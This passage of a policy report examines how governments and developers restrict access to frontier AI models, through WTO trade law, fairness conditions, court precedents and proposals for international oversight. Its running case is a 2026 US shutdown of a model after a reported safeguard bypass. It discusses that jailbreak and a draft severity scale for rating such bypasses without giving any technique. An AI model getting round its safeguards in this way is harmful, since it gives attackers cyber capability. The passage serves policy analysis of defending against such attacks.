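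The United States kept the law but applied it differently. Under guidelines issued in 1999, it accepted foreign programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness", even if they did not use the American device. It also let in shrimp from countries without a certificate if the shrimp had been caught with the device. A country likely to be refused would receive a preliminary notice that gave reasons, suggested how it could qualify, and invited further information. American officials also joined talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

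Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before it could impose a ban. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, because such a requirement would give every negotiating partner a veto. It held that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate an agreement were enough, provided they were comparable across regions and continued while the ban was in force.

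According to the WTO's summary of the 1998 ruling, the United States lost because it discriminated, not because it tried to protect the environment. The 2001 ruling confirmed this by allowing a powerful country to restrict trade on its own initiative, for the same purpose and under the same statute, once it had made the process fairer. Trade law therefore requires less than Pettit does, since Malaysia could demand a hearing but not control over the restriction.

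A hearing is useful only to a country that can afford lawyers. According to the foreword to *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence* (Srivastava and Ahuja, 2002), an Indian study of the dispute, developing countries lack the resources and expertise to argue such cases effectively. India and its partners did win the first round, but four governments had shared the work.

### Why shrimp are an imperfect guide to AI

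The American ban applied to imports, whereas AI restrictions apply to American exports. This makes little difference for chips. Howse notes that the GATT's basic rule against bans and quotas covers both, so a country refused chips could begin a complaint under the same article that the four Asian governments used.

Remote access to a model is harder to fit into trade law because it is a service. BnB Legal's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* explains that under the GATS, governments promise to let foreign service providers into their markets. The United States has promised to let foreign firms sell certain services to Americans, but it has made no comparable promise that Anthropic will sell to Kenyans. If a government has broken no promise, a tribunal does not consider the clause on arbitrary discrimination. Kenya would probably have a weaker case over the June letter than over a cap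 on chips, even though the letter was much more abrupt.

A shrimp exporter could also do something to qualify, such as changing its nets. The June letter sorted people by nationality, and the bank could not have regained access by improving its security or screening its staff.

The harm also comes at a different stage. A turtle drowns before the shrimp is sold, and inspectors can check the boat. With AI, the harm depends on what customers do after getting access, and hostile customers will lie about their plans. Officials therefore have better reasons to be cautious about strangers and to keep some of their methods secret. These differences affect how strict each condition should be, but a refused customer has just as much interest in knowing why.

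### The security exception

A government defending AI controls at the WTO would probably rely on Article XXI, the security exception, rather than Article XX. Article XXI does not mention arbitrary discrimination. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or to goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a similar exception.

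No panel interpreted this exception until 2019. The dispute began after Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing the two countries' border on their way to Kazakhstan. Russia argued that once it had invoked the exception, the panel could not review the matter. The United States, which was not a party, also said the panel could not review it.

The WTO panel rejected this argument. It accepted that governments have wide latitude to decide what is necessary, but held that whether a war or emergency exists is a fact outsiders can check. If governments could decide that too, there would have been no point in listing three circumstances. The panel also examined the drafting of the exception in 1947, when the American delegation considered and turned down a proposal from its own War Department's representative to let each country interpret the exception for itself.

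The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) adds that governments must use the exception in good faith and may not relabel ordinary commercial interests as security interests. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was close to war and the panel required only a plausible connection between that conflict and the restrictions.

An American chip control might well pass such a lenient test. The panel said that political or economic differences do not by themselves amount to an emergency, so rivalry with China might not be enough. But American lawyers could argue that chip sales might indirectly supply the Chinese military. To defend a limit on sales to Kenya, they would need a plausible account of how chips sold there could end up in China.

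The United States has never accepted that a panel can ask for such an account. In USTR's *United States* (2021), a statement in a dispute over labelling goods from Hong Kong, American lawyers argued that a panel can never find a use of the exception unlawful. The United States lost that case and several others. In January 2023 it appealed rulings it called "damaging and erroneous", according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog.

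Nobody can hear those appeals, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to work since December 2019. In *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, Kho, McNamara and colleagues (2024) report that Washington will not let the system resume until other members agree that each country is the sole judge of its own security. They argue that neither the text nor the history of the GATT supports that position. They cite a 1949 case in which Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences, and the GATT's members considered the complaint and rejected it. Governments were therefore already reviewing export controls two years after they signed the treaty.

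In March 2026 the United States proposed an official interpretation of the WTO security exceptions under which a panel could only record that a government had invoked one. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) compares this with a Biden-era proposal from December 2024, which would still have let an affected country seek to rebalance trade concessions without a ruling on the security question. It is unclear whether the current administration supports that part of the earlier proposal.

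Washington's best argument is that no government will withdraw a measure it believes its security requires, so an adverse ruling only weakens the WTO. This is a good reason to doubt that a ruling would end a restriction, but a government that must explain itself may still narrow a measure or drop a weak justification, as the United States did in the shrimp dispute. Self-restraint has also become less reliable. The Cato Institute finds that governments used the exception sparingly for more than seventy years, but that trade restrictions based on national security have multiplied recently.

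### Sovereign equality and the right to development

Two broader principles of international law are also relevant. Under the UN Charter, all member states are sovereign equals. Under the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, everyone is entitled to take part in development and benefit from it. The declaration is not legally binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

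Neither principle gives the Nairobi bank a right to use Claude. Sovereign equality gives Kenya and the United States the same legal standing, but it does not require either to sell to the other. The right to development does not specify which technologies it includes. Both principles do support the more modest claim that a country's prospects should not be limited without a hearing or by a standard that applies only to weaker states.

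### Six conditions

Together, these sources suggest six conditions for a non-arbitrary restriction:

1. A stated standard. People can read in advance what triggers the restriction and what they would have to do to qualify for access.
2. Tested evidence. Officials have evidence of a danger and grounds for thinking the restriction will reduce it, and someone outside the agency can challenge both.
3. Reasons and notice. Those affected learn what officials have decided and why, with enough warning to adjust.
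4. Like treatment of like cases. Countries, companies and models that pose the same risk face the same rule, and relevant differences between them count.
5. Proportionality and a time limit. The restriction is no broader than the danger requires, and it ends unless officials renew it.
6. Independent review. Someone who did not make the decision can change or cancel it.

Most of these answer a specific failing in the shrimp case. The demand for evidence goes further than the Appellate Body did. The lower panel in that case had already consulted scientific experts, and nobody seriously disputed that trawling killed turtles, but the danger from a particular AI model is often the main point of disagreement. Nicaragua raised a similar objection in 1985, when the United States imposed a total trade embargo on it for national security reasons. Nicaragua argued that a measure must correspond in some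 way to the situation that gave rise to it.

The time limit is also partly specific to AI. Turtles need protection indefinitely, but downloadable models may within months have a hacking ability that only closed models have today. Cremean (2026) supports the other half of the condition, arguing that AI export controls should be narrowly written and weighed against competing considerations.

Treating like cases alike is the hardest condition to apply, because officials must first decide which similarities count. Risk seems the fairest basis for comparison. A model's risk depends on what it can do and how easily someone can bypass its safeguards, and a customer's depends on how likely they are to misuse the technology or pass it on. Nationality can be evidence of risk, since a government can force its own companies to cooperate, but it is weak evidence about a Canadian engineer or a Kenyan bank.

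Officials can still meet these conditions in an emergency, but they would meet some of them later. If they learn of a dangerous flaw on a Friday afternoon, they cannot hold a hearing before restricting access. They can issue the order immediately and provide the evidence, reasons and review within days, as long as the order expires if they don't. They can also publish the standard before any emergency by describing the kind of discovery that would justify such an order.

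The June letter could have followed this pattern by naming the ability that worried officials, giving Anthropic the evidence in writing that evening, covering any other model with the same problem, and expiring after two weeks. The company might still have switched off Fable 5 for the weekend, but it would have known what it had to fix.

### How the main restrictions compare

| Condition | Diffusion Rule | June 2026 letter | China's October draft | Company restrictions |
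|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | Partly: exact limits on chips, vague criteria for countries | No | Mostly: published thresholds, but an unclear ranking test | Varies: clear for ownership, missing for Project Glasswing |
| Tested evidence | Partly: general evidence of diversion, no country assessments | No: Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence | Partly: developers helped revise technical details | Partly: outside experts have tested some of the models |
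| Reasons and notice | Partly: a long explanation and four months' notice, but no reasons for each country | No: no reasons and reportedly ninety minutes' notice | Partly: a month for comments, but immediate registration | Partly: general reasons, few for individual refusals |
| Like treatment | No: similar countries in different tiers | No: one company's models, and every foreigner alike | Mostly: based on technology more than destination | Partly: ownership and location stand in for risk |
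| Proportionality and time limit | Partly: small orders exempt, caps set only to 2027 | No: a worldwide ban, though lifted after 18 days | Partly: online use stays open | Partly: only the riskiest models are tightly held |
| Independent review | Very little | Very little | On paper, for exporters | No: only by the same company |

These judgements are rough, and the comparison makes China look better than it should. Its draft has not taken effect, and officials could apply a clear text unfairly, as American officials did with the shrimp law. The right to sue also offers less protection where a court is unlikely to overrule the ministry. But the draft shows that a government can publish thresholds for dangerous AI, including for technology that finds software flaws, without revealing how to build it.

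The Diffusion Rule did fairly well on the conditions that a detailed written rule can satisfy. BIS explained the rule's general purpose at length and let the control on model weights loosen as open models improved, which is an unusually good example of proportionality. The rule did worst in sorting countries. BIS gave Portugal no individual reasons it could dispute and no procedure for asking to move to a less restricted group. The United States had treated countries missing from its list of approved shrimp exporters in much the same way.

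The letter's most serious fault may have been its failure to treat like cases alike. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale, although by Anthropic's account they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. If that ability was the danger, officials should have restricted all three models or none. If the danger was something else that Fable 5 could do, they needed to say what it was. A duty to treat like cases alike would have forced them to state their reasons in either case.

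It is less obvious that a private company should have to meet all six conditions. A shop can usually turn away a customer without holding a hearing. The conditions become more reasonable as customers have fewer alternatives, and when a government helps choose the customers, as it did with Mythos 5. In those cases, a published standard and a second opinion from outside the company would be a small burden on a developer.

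A restriction can score well on this table and still be useless, and a single official acting on a hunch can stop a real attack. The conditions are worth having because officials sometimes make mistakes, and the people harmed are often the first to notice.

### When secrecy is necessary

Defenders of closed decisions argue that publishing evidence can help attackers. If the Commerce Department had described the bypass of Fable 5 in detail on 12 June, others could have copied it that night. Trade law lets governments withhold information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests, as *The National Security Exception at the WTO* explains.

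The objection is strong against publishing the technical evidence but much weaker against the other conditions. Officials can announce that a model helps users attack computer networks, and that they will restrict any model above a certain level of ability, without explaining how to carry out an attack. They can tell a rejected applicant that its ownership or security was the problem. They can also keep the cyber test secret while saying which models must take it.

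Secret evidence can also be tested in private. In June, the obvious people to consult were Anthropic's own engineers. Withholding the details from them protected nothing, because they already knew everything about the model, and they needed the details to repair it. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine evidence that even the company should not see, such as information from a spy.

The case for secrecy also weakens with time, because describing a bypass does far less harm once the developer has fixed it. Anthropic published an account of Amazon's findings within three weeks of the letter. A rule could therefore let officials withhold evidence for a fixed period, then require them to release it or justify keeping it secret.

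Some cases would remain difficult. If the evidence came from a source inside a foreign government, officials might never be able to show it to the customer they refused. That customer would have to trust a reviewer it did not choose, which is unsatisfactory but better than trusting the agency that made the decision.

### Can a fair procedure apply an unjust sorting?

Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, raised a deeper objection four days before the June letter. In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Kumar argues that American chip controls create a legal hierarchy of countries, and compares them to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permanently divided the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. A country in the middle tier had no forum to contest its place, no right to an explanation and no appeal. Kumar writes as if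 the tiers still mattered in 2026, more than a year after BIS stopped enforcing them, but the argument applies to any ranking of countries.

Kumar proposes remedies similar to the conditions above: public criteria, a role for affected states in setting them, and some procedure for review. But Kumar also warns that principled criteria would still sort countries, and that the states with the most advanced technology would have the most influence over which criteria counted as principled.

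Suppose the United States licensed advanced chips only for countries with experienced export inspectors, reliable electricity and data centres guarded around the clock. It could publish this standard, support it with evidence of smuggling, apply it identically to every country, review it each year and allow appeals. Malawi would still be refused, mostly because it is poor.

The shrimp rulings offer a partial answer. The Appellate Body found that identical rules can still be unfair. It objected that American officials ignored local conditions, gave some countries far less time than others, and helped some with the technology while neglecting the rest. If the same reasoning applied to chips, Malawi could meet the standard in its own way, perhaps by storing its chips in a neighbour's guarded data centre. If the United States helped Poland train inspectors, it would also have to make a comparable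 effort with Malawi.

This makes the sorting fairer but does not end it. The Appellate Body asked the United States to make an equal effort with each exporting country, but never required it to make up for their poverty. Its 2001 ruling also left American officials in charge of the certificates. Pettit would presumably still call this domination, because the exporting countries have a right to be heard but no control over the outcome.

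Kumar still supports reform, arguing that some sorting systems are better than others. COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War committee, gave the countries it targeted no part in its decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, admitted more states, published its control lists and reviewed them regularly. Powerful countries still dominated it, but outsiders could read the lists and argue about what was on them.

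## Which domestic safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

Between them, the best American proposals would make officials state a standard, show their evidence and defend a restriction before a judge within days. Together these safeguards would probably have made the June 2026 shutdown shorter or narrower. However, no proposal contains all of them, and users abroad would gain few rights. Under similar American procedures, hearings have exposed serious factual mistakes, but some companies stayed restricted even after winning in court.

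### Writing a standard into law

Three days after the June letter, Rozenshtein argued that if Washington wanted to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should give it "meaningful standards and a defined process". He did not suggest which models a law should cover or how much risk is too much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that the United States already had a licensing system in practice, but nobody knew its requirements, not even the administration.

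Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a more detailed answer two days before the letter, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. The power would cover only four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

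In an accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. The rules would apply only to those that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company recommends using the definition of a catastrophe in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

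A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not published the required safety documents or completed an independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

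The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic lists several ways to limit this power. The agency might have to sue the developer instead of issuing orders itself. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could ask for fast court review. But Anthropic offers these limits as options, so Congress could adopt the power without them.

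Anthropic would be one of the companies regulated, but it published the proposal before the June letter, so the proposal was not a response to it. The duty of equal treatment would address the letter's most serious fault, its focus on one company's models. However, the fourth ground is less precise than it looks, because one evaluator might call a 1 percent chance of catastrophe "significant" while another might require 10 percent.

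The proposal also deals awkwardly with problems discovered after a release. Anthropic suggests that the agency should not act on its own assessment of risk. Under that rule, officials who received Amazon's warning would have had to either persuade a court that the danger was imminent or wait for an evaluator to confirm it.

Some improvements do not need a new law. Just Security suggested in June that the Commerce Department could publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would end the restriction, and whether other models were likely to face the same problem. This would have taken the department very little effort and helped other developers judge whether their models might be restricted too.

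### Who tests the evidence?

Amodei would let either a government agency or government-authorised private organisations assess models. Under Anthropic's framework, an assessor would see the developer's full risk report and its most capable models, question the company, and publish a review, including any points on which it disagrees. The assessor could not have a financial interest in the developer. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient assessor, the government could rate assessors and assign the best ones at random.

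The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different plan, in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute warns that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allowed. It also suggests government testing might be faster than building a private assessment industry from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers.

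The Fable 5 case shows how little testing alone can settle. Testers had examined the model at length before launch, yet Amazon reported a bypass within days. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards, so a good assessment would probably have let the model go on sale on 9 June, and officials would have faced the same problem on 12 June. Outside assessors would have been more useful that weekend, when the two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found and had nobody neutral to ask.

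### A scale for measuring bypasses

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for this kind of dispute, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, from CJS-0 (no real concern) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

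| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass gives attackers abilities they can't get from existing tools, and helps even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, so the user needs little skill with AI |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

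A bypass that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

According to Anthropic's account of June, other available models could reproduce the results of Amazon's bypass, so it would probably also be CJS-0. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, instead described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". With the scale, the two sides could at least have identified where they disagreed. They could have tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything new by running the same material through other models.

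But that test covers only what someone has already tried. A bypass that produced minor results in Amazon's report might produce worse ones for a more skilled attacker, so an assessor would need time to explore it. The draft lets assessors raise a score if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but never lower it. This is a sensible precaution, but it also lets an official who has already decided on a high score assign one. It would be safer for someone other than the developer or the government to do the scoring.

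The scale does not specify what should happen at each level. Congress could make it more useful by allowing emergency restrictions only at CJS-3 or above and requiring a new score before each renewal. A new score would be needed because a bypass may become less important even if nobody fixes it, as the Log4Shell example shows.

### Deadlines and votes in Congress

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when officials miss it. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release its model, so a short deadline would favour the developer. A restriction that expires after two weeks also puts the burden on officials, who must find enough evidence to renew it. The June letter had no expiry date, so Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the restrictions.

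Lawmakers have concentrated on chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing exports of advanced AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Maduro. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, Congress would have 30 days to block the export through a joint resolution. If Congress did nothing, the department could issue the licence. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* adds that the bill would cancel existing licences for these exports and rule out general licences, which cover many sales at once.

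FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it copies the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. That process has rarely restrained a determined president, because the president can veto a joint resolution. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Notification still gives lawmakers a chance to bargain before a sale. *Say no to veto* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects that the bill would add legislative gridlock to already complicated controls.

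The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on 21 January 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026). Senators introduced their own version on 30 April (American Institute of Physics, *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, was still pending in the Senate at the end of June.

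The OVERWATCH Act would not have helped Anthropic's customers, because it covers chips rather than models and lets Congress block permissions but not overturn refusals. A more useful rule would have required the Commerce Department to send Congress its evidence for the June letter within a few days. Members of the intelligence committees could have read the classified parts. They could not have restored the service, but officials might have prepared a better case if they had known that someone would check it soon.

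### What companies have won in court

The best-known precedent for a hearing on secret national security concerns is the case of Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In March 2012, Ralls bought four companies to develop wind farms in Oregon. The US Navy worried about one site near a base where it trained drone pilots. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases, restricted the project. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell.

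In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, Judge Henderson (2014) acknowledged that the law barred courts from reviewing the president's action. But the appeals court in Washington held that it could still decide whether the process was constitutional. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it respond. Ralls had presented its own case to CFIUS, but that was not enough because it had never known which concerns to address.

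Ralls still could not keep its wind farms. The president's order stayed in force while CFIUS reconsidered, and according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, unclassified papers were unlikely to help the company answer the real concerns. The two sides settled in 2015. That November, Martin (2015) reported in *CFIUS* that the committee had let Ralls sell its development rights to a named investor.

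In August 2026 the same appeals court extended the rule to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Defense Department had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain government contracts and grants. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence before listing it. Officials could delay this step only for a specific reason, and a general appeal to national security was not enough. Hesai didn't have to prove that a hearing would have changed the result. But the court left the listing in place while the department redid the process.

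Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows more clearly what a hearing can accomplish. In February and March 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, barred defence contractors from doing business with it, and designated the company a supply chain risk. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after two of those three actions. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation.

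In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this was technically impossible. Anthropic could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and the department tested each new version first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August and said the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked before acting.

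Due process is harder to apply to the June letter. Anthropic would need to show that the letter took away something the Constitution protects, perhaps its existing contracts with customers. Officials could also argue that an active bypass left no time for a hearing beforehand, which courts accept in real emergencies. Anthropic might therefore have won only a right to see the evidence and answer it soon after the shutdown.

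Courts can do more when they are allowed to examine the government's reasons. Also in August, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), another federal judge blocked the listing of the Chinese biotechnology company WuXi AppTec because all three of the Defense Department's reasons were factually deficient. WuXi relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly does not apply to export controls. Congress could therefore strengthen review by letting judges apply the same test to orders that restrict AI models.

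*Ralls* does not entitle a company to see classified evidence, so a judge or panel with access to secrets would have to review it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has played this role for US surveillance requests since 1978. It usually hears only from the government and has rejected very few requests outright, so an AI panel would need someone to argue the other side. Anthropic might have been able to argue its own case, since the Defense Department had given it a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. A developer without clearance would need a cleared lawyer to represent it.

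### Getting off the Entity List

The United States already gives foreign companies one way to contest an export restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people abroad who generally need a licence to receive American goods or technology. BIS (2008) stated explicitly that anyone on the list had a right to ask for removal.

Removing a company from the list is harder than adding one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* assigns these decisions to a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removal requires a unanimous vote. One department can therefore block a removal unless another takes the dispute to a higher committee and eventually to the president. The applicant gets a written decision, though the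 regulation does not require it to include reasons, and cannot appeal within the agency.

Few companies seem to try. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* describes a 2026 notice in which the department estimated that it would receive 20 requests, including those for a separate list of companies it could not verify. The Entity List alone covered more than 3,400 entities in September 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion*:

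20 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 0.6%

The department estimates that preparing a request takes about 15 hours, so the paperwork is unlikely to be the main deterrent. Some listed companies may be unable to rebut the accusations, and others may expect to lose.

Requests for removal sometimes succeed. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security took nine parties off the list at their request. But Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 143 additions in 2025 and only one removal. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* says that removal followed new information and promises of better compliance. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE left in 2017, after it pleaded guilty to export violations and agreed to pay more than $1 billion, as The Wire China recounts. BIS publishes removals as rules but sends refusals to the applicants,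 which makes the success rate hard to calculate.

This record suggests that a right to petition is weak if the agencies that imposed a restriction also decide whether to lift it. In any case, Anthropic's customers could not have used this procedure in June, because they were not on the list and the restriction came from a letter to someone else.

### The June case under a full procedure

Suppose Congress had already combined the strongest of these safeguards. Outside assessors would test models against a published standard. Officials could immediately restrict a dangerous model for up to 14 days, but they would have to give the developer their evidence and defend the order before a judge with a security clearance. The timings below are assumptions, but officials, assessors or judges could plausibly carry out each step.

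| Date | What happened | What a full procedure would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Testers examined Fable 5, but no law set a standard it had to meet | Assessors publish their conclusions before the release |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received a letter without reasons | The order names the dangerous ability, includes Amazon's report and expires on 26 June |
| 6:51 pm | Anthropic's reported deadline passed | Anthropic blocks the dangerous use, or the whole model if necessary, and tells customers why |
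| Late Friday night | Anthropic disputed the danger publicly | Its engineers reproduce the bypass and begin testing other models |
| Saturday 13 June | Both models were offline | An outside assessor repeats the tests and gives the bypass a severity score |
| Monday 15 June | No judge heard the case | A cleared judge hears both sides in private |
| Wednesday 17 June | Both models were still offline | The judge confirms, narrows or cancels the order and publishes a summary |
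| 26 June | Approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 | The order expires unless the judge renews it on current evidence |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls | Any remaining restriction has a published reason and end date |

If the assessor had agreed with Anthropic that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, Fable 5 could have returned on 17 June, after about five days instead of 19. Officials would also have had to explain why they had left comparable models on sale.

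If the bypass was as serious as Sacks said, the judge would probably have kept the order in force until Anthropic fixed it. The company announced its new classifier at the end of June, so the public might have waited just as long. But Anthropic would have had the technical details in writing from the start, and the same restriction would have applied to any other model with the same weakness.

A narrower order might have left most customers unaffected. Anthropic says it can make its classifiers more cautious, so that they catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. It could have blocked almost all security work on Friday night and let the Nairobi bank keep summarising loan applications. This might not have worked, because a bypass is by definition a way around such filters, but a judge could have asked the assessor to find out.

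Anthropic says Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. If so, the discovery gave little to Glasswing partners who already had Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Officials might have had a good reason to take Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to fix software, but this procedure would have required them to state that reason within three days.

### Delay, capture and pressure

Existing procedures are too slow for cases like the order to Anthropic, which lasted 18 days. In the company's earlier suit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the Defense Department's measures 27 days after the first of them, which is fast for a court. The committee in charge of the Entity List has 30 days to vote. When Ralls bought its wind farms, CFIUS and the president could take up to 90 days in total, and Ralls then waited almost 22 months for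 its appeal ruling. Since a downloadable model may match a restricted one within about five months, a right to a hearing does little good without a deadline for holding it.

Developers might also complain that testing delays releases. This is a real drawback, especially if assessors are short of staff, but developers can plan for a 30-day review far more easily than for an unexpected letter on a Friday evening.

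Large companies may turn the rules to their own advantage. The newsletter writer saanyaojha warns in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that safety regulation can become "an incumbent moat", because big developers can afford lawyers and auditors while smaller ones struggle to pay for them. No threshold avoids both burdening small companies and exempting dangerous models. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most small companies, but they would also exempt a company with a dangerous model and modest sales, unless it spent over $1 billion a year on research and development.

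Large companies could also influence the rules through technical standards. Anthropic and its partners are drafting the severity scale, and they sell the models it would apply to. They know more about bypasses than almost anyone, so excluding them would be a mistake. But a government that adopted their scale should let independent researchers and smaller competitors propose changes.

The power to license can also be used to pressure companies. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* points out that CFIUS's power to issue orders helps it in negotiations even "when it looms unused", because a company knows what could happen if it rejects the committee's terms. Anthropic faced more direct pressure from the Defense Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had punished the company for criticising the government's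 views on military AI.

Political considerations can also make controls too lenient, because officials who can trade a restriction for something else have an incentive to consider more than the danger. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had added no names for eight months, after averaging one set of additions every 35 days from 2018 to 2024. Sources told Malay Mail (2026) that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties for fear of raising tensions with China.

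These are good reasons to limit a licensing power, but weaker reasons to oppose a statute, because officials already used a general export law against Anthropic, and that law requires almost none of these safeguards. Informal pressure would be harder to control. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so there was no order for a judge to review. A law could require officials to put such requests in writing and disclose them after a short delay.

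### Customers abroad

Most of these safeguards would help the developer, not the people who use its models. Anthropic's framework lets a developer challenge a restriction but makes no similar provision for customers. The American court that ruled for Anthropic in August noted that some foreign targets of national security measures have no due process rights. Hesai did win a right to a hearing, but it had sued together with its subsidiary Hesai Inc., and the government had named Hesai directly, advantages the Nairobi bank would not have.

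US officials recognize the risk of this kind of dependence for their own country. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the letter, under which no company should be able to disable an AI system that American national security staff rely on. The US government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments that relied on its models.

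Congress could give foreign customers some protection even if the Constitution does not. It could let a bank or hospital ask for an exemption directly, require an answer within a week, and allow one representative to apply for a whole group of similar users. The Entity List shows that US law can grant foreigners a right to petition, and that the decision should go to someone other than the departments that imposed the restriction.

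## Could international oversight guarantee fair access?

No international body can guarantee anyone access to a frontier model today, and none of the main proposals would fully guarantee it. A government that thinks its security is at stake will keep the power to cut off foreign customers, but international rules could require it to give warning, explain its decision and accept a quick outside review. The proposals fall into four groups: a club of trusted allies, a shared list of controlled technology, access in return for safety obligations, and an independent reviewer for people who are refused access. All four have precedents, mostly in the control of arms, nuclear fuel and terrorist finance.

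### Trusted partners

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the June letter to Anthropic. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), they discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Several delegates raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had sent the letter. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

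One of the two assurances the allies wanted was access to the best defensive tools. No European bank had Mythos, and the EU wanted at least to study it. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes French fears that allies would be denied such models just as they needed them to protect energy, water and health networks.

The other was that a service would remain available once bought. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports President Macron's argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. On this view, a guarantee of continued access would also benefit the seller.

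Reuters' sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved countries, every German bank might qualify while the Nairobi bank waited for Kenya's government to negotiate. If it approved companies, the Nairobi bank could apply based on its own security.

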